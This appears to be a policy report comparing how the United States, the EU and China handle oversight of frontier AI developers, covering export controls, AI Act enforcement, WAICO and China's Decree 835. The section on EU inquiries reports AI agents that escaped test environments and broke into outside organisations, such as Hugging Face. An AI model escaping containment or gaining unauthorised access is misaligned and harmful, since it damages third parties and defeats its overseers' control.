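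A clearer break in British access came in September, when no export order was in force. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the British institute access, although it gave access to comparable American organisations. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic did not explain its decision, so it is unclear whether the company was following the administration's wishes, guessing at them, or acting for its own reasons.

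One withheld model is weak evidence of a policy, especially as the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute nevertheless expects more such cases, because Washington increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Because Britain's access was voluntary, its government could not compel the company to provide the model or penalise it for refusing, and publicly stressed how closely it works with Anthropic.

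### Talks with China and American support for wider rules

The administration has been willing to discuss AI risks with China, its main rival, and official talks resumed in May 2026 for the first time since 2024. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026). The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The reported agreement did not include inspection, and each government can decide what to tell the other.

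At home, the administration has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. In an executive order of 2 June, it asked developers to submit their models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days, but companies lobbied against it. On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. Trump called it morally binding, but the federal government cannot enforce it.

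Some American companies want international measures that go further than this. Anthropic repeated its call for a global pause in AI development in June, the same month it was negotiating with Lutnick. By the time Trump spoke at the UN, several other leaders of the American industry had called for a coordinated slowdown. Companies that call for a pause while they continue to release models invite some scepticism, but their public position is very different from the administration's.

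American politicians have also supported international rules. In March 2024 the Biden administration led the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which all 193 members adopted by consensus. This shows that the American attitude to UN work on AI can change with the president. But the resolution was non-binding and provided for no inspections, so it does not show that a Democratic president would have accepted foreign inspection of OpenAI.

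Politicians who criticize the June order's export controls on AI do not necessarily want international inspections. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), members of Congress raised questions about the order's effect on American competitiveness and on the future release of models.

### Which motives fit the record

Commercial advantage is the motive officials state most openly. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* connects the American position to a July 2025 executive order on AI exports, which aimed to have the world adopt American technology and standards. Helberg has promised to resist the "extraterritorial reach" of burdensome regulation, according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports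 that even when Lutnick approved Fable 5's return, he said the review would "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

Profit probably does not fully explain the administration's position. If it did, the administration should be bargaining over terms, such as visits to Chinese developers as well. Instead, it opposed any institution at the G20. That might be an opening position, but Trump and his officials have repeated it for more than a year without naming terms they would accept.

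The Anthropic case supports the security motive better than the speeches do. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports the danger that the Commerce Department cited, and CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on the day the order ended. Those fears concerned foreign users. When Kratsios and Trump rejected international bodies, they talked mainly about growth, leadership and sovereignty rather than the danger of spies among the inspectors. They also fear losing ground to China, which Hürriyet Daily News gives as a reason for Trump's repeated refusals.

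CSIS attributes part of the American position to scepticism about large-scale dangers from AI, and Kratsios's speech in September 2025 fit that description. By the summer of 2026, however, the same administration was worried enough about cyberattacks to take a commercial model away from its users. Its opposition to international bodies did not soften as its concern grew, so scepticism can hardly be the main cause.

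Lobbying probably shaped details such as the shorter testing period. It explains the rejection of international bodies less well, because Trump kept to that position against the public advice of several industry leaders, and his administration was at times in open conflict with Anthropic.

The desire to keep the final say best fits US conduct. The administration accepts information from China, British tests of American models, and fairly heavy supervision by its own officials. At its request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. But the administration consistently rejects outside bodies with authority over the industry.

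So Washington does not object to oversight as such, but it seems reluctant to bind itself. The June order came in a private letter that Lutnick could rewrite, the accord with the companies has no legal force, and either government can let the dialogue with China lapse. The administration might even refuse a treaty that kept foreigners out of American laboratories by having CAISI run every test, because the United States would still have to answer to someone else for the results. Earlier administrations accepted international inspection of American chemical plants in 1997 but rejected a similar scheme for biology in 2001, so a refusal would be this administration's choice rather than a fixed American rule.

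## The European Union: direct supervision of American and French AI developers

France has accepted outside supervision of its AI champion, Mistral, which the United States refuses for American developers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can require Mistral to hand over documents, open its models for testing or take a model off the market, and the French government cannot exempt the company. These powers come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

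The same office supervises OpenAI and Anthropic, but the United States, unlike France, has no say in how it is run. The Commission has the same legal powers over these companies as over Mistral, so the case helps to show how much having a say in how the overseer is run matters to a government.

### From a request for documents to a ban

The relevant part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Every company that offers one in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The Act identifies these models by the amount of computation used in training, and *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*,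 an online encyclopedia article, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 88* gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce these duties, and the Commission delegates the work to the AI Office. A French regulator therefore cannot take over a case against Mistral.

The AI Office prefers to start with regular, informal discussions with developers, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". If they fail, Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The demand must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers.

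Under Article 92, the AI Office can also test the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives but does not need the board's consent. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out how deeply the Commission may test a model. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which makes it harder for the developer to see the test questions and prepare a model to answer them well.

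If the tests reveal a serious problem, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the company reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In urgent cases, the July regulation allows the Commission to issue an interim order keeping a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence of a breach.

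The Act calls many of these steps "requests", but a company that ignores one risks a fine. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it, so the maximum can be a larger share of turnover for a small European champion than for an American giant, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

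Developers have some protection. Before it fines a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply. Outside experts must be independent of AI developers and keep what they learn confidential. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine, but it can also increase one.

These articles do not mention entering a company's premises. The Commission can search offices in competition cases, so its powers over AI developers are weaker in that respect, though access to the weights may reveal more than a search would.

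The AI Office may also lack the people to use all its powers. Before enforcement began, the news service Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission lists two Americans and a Chinese researcher among the members. All members serve in a personal capacity, so the panel gives the American and Chinese governments no influence over the office's work.

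### The revolt of November 2023

Several governments tried to prevent the EU from getting these powers. In the 2023 negotiations with the member states over the final text of the Act, the European Parliament wanted binding rules on foundation models, the usual name at the time for general-purpose models. At a technical meeting on 9 November, representatives of several member states objected to any such rules. The Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

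Nine days later, Italy, France and Germany, the EU's three largest economies, objected in writing. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. Under this approach, a bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan would have legal duties, but the company that built the model would mostly follow a code of conduct.

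The three governments called their plan "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would have to publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A governance body could check the cards, but it would impose no penalties at first. The EU could add penalties later if developers repeatedly broke the code and did not correct the breaches.

The argument for regulating uses had some merit, since the same model can write a school essay or screen job applicants, and a regulator can judge those uses more easily than the model in general. But regulating uses works badly for dangers that arise before anyone has chosen one, such as a model escaping from a test. It also leaves the company that knows most about the model with the fewest duties. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, replied that even minimal self-regulation would need to cover transparency and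 cybersecurity, which the Parliament was already asking for.

In the paper, the governments stated their economic aim openly and did not argue that Brussels might leak military secrets. They wanted rules under which "European players can emerge" in a global race, and they warned about administrative burdens.

France, Germany and Italy probably had aims beyond taking business from American rivals, however. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* describes an earlier suggestion by the Parliament to make the code binding only on the largest providers, most of them American. The three governments rejected it because customers might trust smaller European companies less if those companies followed weaker rules, and their paper opposed any two-tier system for foundation models. They may also have expected their own champions to grow into the stricter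 category.

Most explanations of the revolt featured two companies. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) named them as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German developer with funding from SAP and Bosch. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, who led the company's lobbying, had been Macron's digital minister until 2022. According to Social Europe, he also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty".

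The companies had unusually good access to the French president. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes a dinner at the Élysée Palace with Macron, Mistral and another French start-up, Dust. Stanislas Polu, Dust's founder, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he could say something one week and hear the head of state announce a decision based on it the next. Polu may have exaggerated his influence, and the campaign group had an interest in quoting him, but one would expect the timing he described if companies were shaping the French position.

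Lobbying by a national champion explains Italy's position less well, because Italy had no developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha. The champions invoked sovereignty, but their interests were not always consistent with it. Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*.

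The three governments could delay the Act but could not stop it on their own. They represented nearly half of the EU's population, but EU voting rules normally require at least four governments to block a law. The Parliament also refused to give way. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* quotes Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, as saying that leaving the issue to later decisions was "not the desired scenario".

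The Commission then proposed a compromise that avoided the term "foundation models" but still required the makers of the most powerful models to document them and accept official monitoring. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text in February 2024.

| | The three governments' paper | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | Code of conduct and model cards | Binding duties, with a voluntary code of practice as one way to meet them |
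| Extra duties for the most powerful models | None | Yes, normally above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Penalties | None at first | None in the first year; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Supervisor | A governance body to check model cards | The Commission, with exclusive powers |

France, Germany and Italy lost on the main point, since developers now have legal duties and a supervisor that can punish them. But the three governments also won significant concessions. Developers helped to write the code of practice, and the duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them, much like the trial period without penalties that the governments had asked for.

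### What Mistral and France have sought since

Mistral has complied with the Act while asking for it to be scaled back. The European Commission lists it among the companies that signed the code of practice, alongside Aleph Alpha, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta refused to sign and complained that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as DeepLearning.AI reported in *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. Meta still has to obey the Act, and signing the code mostly gives a company a more predictable way to satisfy the regulator, so a signature is weak evidence that the company welcomes supervision.

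In July 2025, about fifty members of the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of European companies, called for a moratorium on the Act, according to ActuIA's *AI Act*. Mistral supported a pause. That November, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, the French and German governments asked for a 12-month delay to the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions.

They got more than that for some uses. In 2026, the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. The European Commission gives the new dates for high-risk systems in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 when the AI is part of a product that other EU laws already regulate.

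The delay did not cover the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on schedule on 2 August 2026. France and Germany had argued in 2023 that the EU should regulate the uses of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct. Three years later, the EU was enforcing the rules on models, while companies that use AI in high-risk ways had extra time to comply.

Developers have until August 2027 to bring general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission.

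The Omnibus also gave Brussels more authority. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the original proposal as amendments to "further centralise" enforcement. The AI Office now enforces some of the Act's other rules when the same company supplies both an AI system and the model it runs on. If Mistral sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises the chatbot as well as the model.

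The French government therefore won a delay but agreed to a stronger central supervisor in the same package. It would probably have fought the supervisor harder if it had mainly feared losing authority to Brussels. Concerns about cost and competitiveness fit the French record better, as they did in 2023.

It is less clear how closely the AI Office has looked at Mistral. The office mostly talks with developers in private, and it did not name the companies that received its first formal demands.

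### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission started using its formal powers within weeks. By early September 2026, it had asked some developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said it had not written to every developer because it had already held close discussions with some.

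In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment during the summer and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

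OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Britain's AI Security Institute could not send such requests when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that Virkkunen described the first requests in speeches on 9 and 14 October without naming the recipients. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

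The inquiries had not become formal proceedings by early December, but Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

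### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can punish the companies, because both incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) of the Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and used only for scientific research. Lawmakers explained the exemptions by writing that the Act should support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

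On a plain reading, the first exemption helps OpenAI and Anthropic, because their staff were testing models and the Act does not exclude tests that end badly.

The Commission could reply that the exemption covers only the time before release. If a company was testing a model that customers could already buy, or a slightly changed version of one, the exemption arguably no longer applied. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act may also apply once a company starts using a model internally. A developer whose engineers work with a new model every day could then have duties before releasing it to the public. Apollo Research accepts that earlier experiments and training fall outside the Act.

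The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic system on patients. The agents' attacks on real computers are a poor fit for that definition because they were accidental, and the companies had meant to keep the agents inside a test environment.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg about another approach, which treats the incidents as evidence that the companies failed to assess risk properly during internal research. This seems more promising for models that the companies later sold than for those that never left the laboratory, because a developer must assess a powerful model's dangers before releasing it.

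The dispute exposes a weakness in supervision that depends on market access. An AI agent can escape long before its developer puts it on the market. If the companies' reading is right, the Commission can demand a model's weights after release but has no power over the tests in which the model first became dangerous.

### The American response

The Trump administration's attacks on EU enforcement against American technology companies have mainly concerned laws other than the AI Act. In July 2026, members of Congress urged Trump to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulate competition and content on large online platforms, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 allows the United States to answer unfair foreign trade practices with tariffs. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the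 lawmakers complained of unfair treatment of Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon, a charge the Commission has consistently rejected.

Trump announced a Section 301 investigation on 24 July, after the EU had fined Google €890 million. He called the EU's fines on Google, Apple and other companies unfair (ABC News, *Trump says US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026) and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

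The Google fine came under a competition law, not the AI Act. The Commission could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, because that power began nine days after Trump's announcement. The trade investigation is therefore evidence of how Washington reacts to European fines on its technology companies, but not a reaction to AI inspections.

The administration appears to have made no comparable public threat over the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries by early December. It may be waiting, since the two companies have so far only had to answer questions. It may also be reluctant to defend Anthropic, whose models it had restricted in June, or to oppose investigating AI agents that break into other companies' systems. A fine or a sales ban would be a much better test of its position.

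A demand for weights could bring the EU and the United States into direct conflict. Giving an American model's weights to a European official would probably count as an export under American law. If the Commerce Department required a licence and refused to grant it, the company would risk European fines for withholding the weights and American penalties for handing them over. Articles 92 and 101 contain no specific exception for a company whose home government forbids it to comply, although the company could argue that it had not broken the rules intentionally or negligently.

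The June order to Anthropic also showed the limits of the Commission's strongest threat, which is to keep a model out of Europe. Washington kept Europeans from using Anthropic's best models for 18 days, and the Commission responded that export controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). A Commission ban would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, which still want European customers. But it would also deprive European companies of tools they may need to defend themselves against cyberattacks, and the Commission has to weigh that loss before it imposes a ban.

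### Why France accepts what Washington attacks

France used its vote on the rules to win concessions in 2023, and in 2025 it could ask for a delay as one of the member states that would decide. The United States could only lobby from outside or threaten retaliation. The Act still went further than France wanted, but having a vote made the defeat tolerable and left room to reopen the question. Mistral can also challenge a fine in a court whose judges the member states appoint together.

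Mistral's duties to the AI Office also apply to OpenAI and Google, which are much larger. In the two-firm example given earlier, an inspected firm lost about half as much when its rival had to bear the same cost. France can accept supervision of Mistral more easily because Mistral's main competitors are also supervised in the European market.

Reciprocity cannot be the whole answer, though, because the American companies face the same duties as Mistral and Washington still objects to European enforcement. Most of the companies that build the largest models are American, so most of the burden falls on them. A French official can see the Act as a restraint on large foreign companies that also binds Mistral, while an American official sees a law written by Europeans that applies mostly to Americans.

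Market access also affects the two governments differently. The Act applies directly in every member state, and France cannot exempt Mistral without breaking EU law and endangering the single market on which its other industries rely. Euro-area governments had already accepted a similar bargain over bank supervision. The US government has no such wider arrangement to protect, and American companies could even leave the European market, though they would lose their revenue there.

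Security matters less in this case than in the American one, partly because the Act does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The French army can therefore use a Mistral system without submitting it to EU oversight. If Mistral also sells the underlying model to civilian customers, the Commission can still examine that model. France nevertheless kept the AI Office largely away from the part of its AI industry that it would least like outsiders to see.

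Of these differences, the shared authority probably matters most. Even if the United States obtained equal duties and a military exemption from the EU, it would still have no vote on the next set of rules. French acceptance also seems to depend on who the overseer is. France did not join the September 2026 call for mandatory testing and a possible new international body, although Mistral is already subject to a supervisor that can demand tests.

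France has also not had to accept the Act's harshest measures, since the Commission has not publicly fined Mistral, demanded its weights or blocked one of its models. If the Commission took one of these steps while a competing American model was still on sale, the French government might repeat some of the arguments it made in 2023.

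## China: support for a world AI organisation and tight control of its own firms

China has helped create an international AI organisation, which the United States refuses to do. In the same year, it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of a start-up with Chinese roots, restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff, and adopted a decree that lets it forbid Chinese firms from cooperating with foreign regulators. The new organisation has no stated power to inspect companies, so China has not yet had to choose between supporting global governance and controlling its own firms.

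### What the World AI Cooperation Organization can do

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no G7 or EU country. Eight more countries signed within weeks, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

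WAICO is independent of the UN, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended its launch and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examines the agreement article by article. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's functions are to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, help members build their own capacity, coordinate governance rules and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and support the UN's work on AI. It could therefore recommend how developers should test their models, but none of these functions involves demanding a company's documents, entering its data centres, testing its models or fining it.

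The agreement also commits WAICO to respect national sovereignty, according to SESEC. China set out the same principle in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

China does not have a veto in WAICO. A council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. At least two-thirds of the members must attend. If all 29 founders joined and only the minimum of 20 attended and voted, 14 could outvote China. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might one day issue legally binding principles without a new treaty, but that would go well beyond the coordination described in Article 3. A member that disliked the result could leave with a year's notice.

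The agreement allows WAICO to accept money from companies if the council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. This is less of a problem for a body that mainly organises training and technical cooperation than it would be for an inspectorate.

China has mostly promised practical help so far. President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to Caixin Global. Veronika Blablová's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (CEIAS, 2026) describes WAICO as mostly a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries.

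Many governments want this kind of help. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first in the consultations before July's UN dialogue on AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. WAICO may therefore lack inspectors because of what its other founders wanted as well as what China would accept.

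### Control over companies, staff and technology

Meta had already bought Manus, an AI start-up, for about $2 billion when Chinese authorities demanded in April 2026 that it reverse the purchase. Meta has since begun separating the two companies' operations and data systems.

New rules on outbound investment followed on 1 July. Companies now need approval to transfer or use abroad any export-controlled goods, technologies, services and related data (Cheng, 2026, *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*). A developer could therefore need permission to move controlled technology to its own foreign subsidiary, even without selling the business.

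Leading AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek also need official approval to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). China had previously applied such restrictions mainly to executives of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some prominent academics.

By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The sources did not describe a complete travel ban, and it is unclear how many families the rule covers.

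Separate exit rules took effect on 15 September. They allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. 黃 reports that the restrictions are meant to keep technology and expertise from reaching the United States, but that there is no evidence that the Manus case directly prompted them.

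On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use controlled models through websites, mobile apps and APIs, which let other software send questions to a model. Transferring the underlying technology or running it on servers abroad could require a licence.

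The draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases. On 22 October, an account affiliated with Chinese state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad.

Under these exemptions, foreign safety testers could still question a Chinese model online, or download its weights if the developer had published them. The American order of June 2026 was stricter on access, since it stopped foreigners from even chatting with two of Anthropic's models.

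Inspectors might need information that published weights do not contain, such as how the developer tested the model, what went wrong during training and what the developer is building next. Under the proposed controls, the developer would probably need a licence for an international body to examine an unreleased model in its own laboratory abroad. The developer's engineers might also need permission to travel there and explain the model.

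### How Decree 835 works

A blocking statute forbids firms to obey or assist a foreign authority without their own government's permission. The EU has had one since 1996, and China's Ministry of Commerce issued its own blocking rules in 2021. The Chinese rules concerned foreign interference in Chinese companies' trade with third countries. State Council Decree 835 covers a much wider range of foreign measures. Li Qiang signed it on 7 April 2026, and it took effect on publication six days later.

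China's Ministry of Justice leads the decision on whether a foreign measure is improper, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China’s New Countermeasures Regulation*. Under Article 6, translated in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), the ministry and other agencies consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct it wants to regulate, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and organisations. They may also consider "other factors", which gives them a lot of discretion.

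The provisions that matter most to an AI developer are in the following table, based on the full text in CISTEC's *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行* (2026).

| Article | Effect |
|---|---|
| 6 | After finding a measure improper, the Ministry of Justice may announce this. Nobody may carry out an improper measure or help to do so, but Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for permission |
| 8 | The government may put foreigners who promote or take part in the measure on a "malicious entity list", freeze their assets in China and stop Chinese firms from sending them data |
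| 12 | Officials may inspect the premises of a firm suspected of complying and copy its documents |
| 13 | Officials may question the firm and order it to correct its conduct, and the Ministry of Justice may issue a prohibition order |
| 14 | Chinese citizens and organisations harmed by a firm's compliance may sue it |
| 17 | A firm that breaches a prohibition order may lose access to government contracts and foreign trade, face limits on cross-border data and travel, and pay a fine |
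| 18 | Violations that amount to crimes lead to prosecution |

A firm faces these consequences in stages. According to CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), the ban on compliance starts with the ministry's announcement, but the administrative penalties apply only if the firm then disobeys a prohibition order. Until then, the main risk for a firm that complies without permission is a lawsuit. The government can also withhold the announcement or the order to avoid a confrontation that would hurt Chinese business.

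### A foreign demand for safety records

In a hypothetical example, a Chinese developer sells access to its model in another country, where criminals use it to attack a hospital's computers. That country's AI regulator orders the developer to submit, within 30 days, the records of the safety tests it ran in China.

Decree 835 could bar the developer from complying only if the Ministry of Justice first decided that the order was improper. The foreign regulator could point to a clear connection with its own country, where the developer sold the model and the attack happened. Its case would be weaker if it also wanted records of an unreleased model that had never left the developer's servers in China. The ministry might still object to sharing the released model's safety records, because they can reveal how to get round the model's safeguards.

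If the ministry declared the order improper, the developer would need permission to comply. It could ask to send a summary of the results without the test questions. The ministry could approve this, allow less or refuse.

If the developer sent the full records without permission, officials could inspect its offices, copy its files and order it to stop cooperating. The order would come too late to protect the records, but the developer would risk the penalties in Article 17 if it then answered the regulator's follow-up questions. Another Chinese company could sue if the records had exposed its trade secrets.

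The foreign regulator might meanwhile fine the developer or ban its model for withholding the records. The developer would have to decide which government could harm it more. If most of its customers and staff were in China, it would probably obey Beijing.

Even if the ministry said nothing, other laws could still restrict a developer. Article 19 of the decree gives priority to laws that have their own rules on data security, export controls or judicial assistance. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids firms to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval. It is debatable whether an AI safety regulator is a law-enforcement body, but a cautious developer would ask its government first. Chinese companies know this kind of restriction because China long stopped them from handing audit papers to foreign regulators.

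The decree could also affect those who help the foreign regulator. If the regulator hired an outside laboratory to analyse the records, China could arguably use Article 8 to put the laboratory on the malicious entity list. CTILS expects the list to include mainly politicians, think tanks and advisers, and generally not commercial companies.

### When the demand comes from a body China has joined

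The decree applies to measures taken by "a foreign state". The EU is not a state, but Squire Patton Boggs expects the decree to cover its measures too. The decree would be harder to apply to an organisation that China had joined, especially if a treaty gave that organisation the right to inspect. Under Article 6, the first thing the Ministry of Justice has to consider is whether a measure violates international law, and China could hardly argue that an inspection it had agreed to did so.

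Decree 835 would therefore probably not prevent such a body from inspecting a Chinese developer. China's export controls, data laws and travel restrictions could still obstruct an inspection, so the government would have to change them or grant permission. A treaty promise of access would oblige it to do so.

International oversight that worked through national governments would avoid most of the conflict with Chinese law, because a Chinese ministry would collect the developer's records and decide what to send abroad.

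China could also accept an international finding but reject a foreign government's attempt to enforce it. If a UN body found a Chinese model unsafe and the United States then ordered the developer to hand over the model's weights, Decree 835 could apply to the order because it would be a foreign state's measure.

### Does China support oversight or only cooperation?

On a sceptical reading, China supports global AI governance because such governance requires little of Chinese firms. WAICO fits this reading well, since it imposes no evident duties on developers and could help them find customers. Blablová expects it to open channels for Chinese AI and build support for China's positions at the UN. Tanner and colleagues report that several participants in a July 2026 expert discussion saw WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments. China also did not join the September call for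 mandatory testing.

China has commercial reasons to spare its developers extra costs. The economist Alicia García Herrero argues in CEIAS's collection that Chinese developers make almost no visible profit from their models, because competition is intense and anyone can run a model whose weights are public. She doubts they will have the money to carry out China's ambitions for AI. An expensive inspection system could make that problem worse.

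The controls on Chinese firms are weaker evidence for the sceptical reading. They seem to be aimed mainly at foreign buyers and the loss of technology and talent to the United States, not at inspectors. A government can stop Meta from buying a start-up and still allow a UN team to examine its safety records. But the controls do show that China wants to decide which people and technologies leave the country, and an inspectorate would need some exceptions to them.

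On the more favourable reading, China objects to supervision by foreign governments but would accept it from a UN body that treated states equally. Decree 835 fits this reading because it targets foreign states and leaves room for treaties. China also founded an organisation in which other members can outvote it, though those votes pose little risk to its companies so far. France accepted supervision of Mistral partly because it had a vote on the rules, and China may also accept oversight more readily if it helps write the rules.

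Some signs suggest that China is interested in shared testing. In July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. But sharing test methods is much easier than letting foreigners use them on an unreleased Chinese model.

Equal treatment could also give China an advantage. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Tanner and colleagues. If inspectors examined every large cluster under the same rules, they would inspect about five times as much computing power in the United States as in China. China might support such a scheme to slow down its rival, regardless of its views on the equality of states.

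The sceptical reading better describes what China has promised, but it is less reliable for predicting what China would refuse, because China did not have to take a position on inspections to found WAICO.

A detailed UN proposal that bound American and Chinese developers equally would be a much better test. If China agreed to let inspectors visit its developers and publish their findings without its approval, the favourable reading would look right. If it still refused after the United States had accepted, the sceptical reading would be hard to reject, unless China could point to specific secrets the proposal failed to protect. If it accepted only on condition that it could veto the findings, that would suggest it cared most about having the final say.

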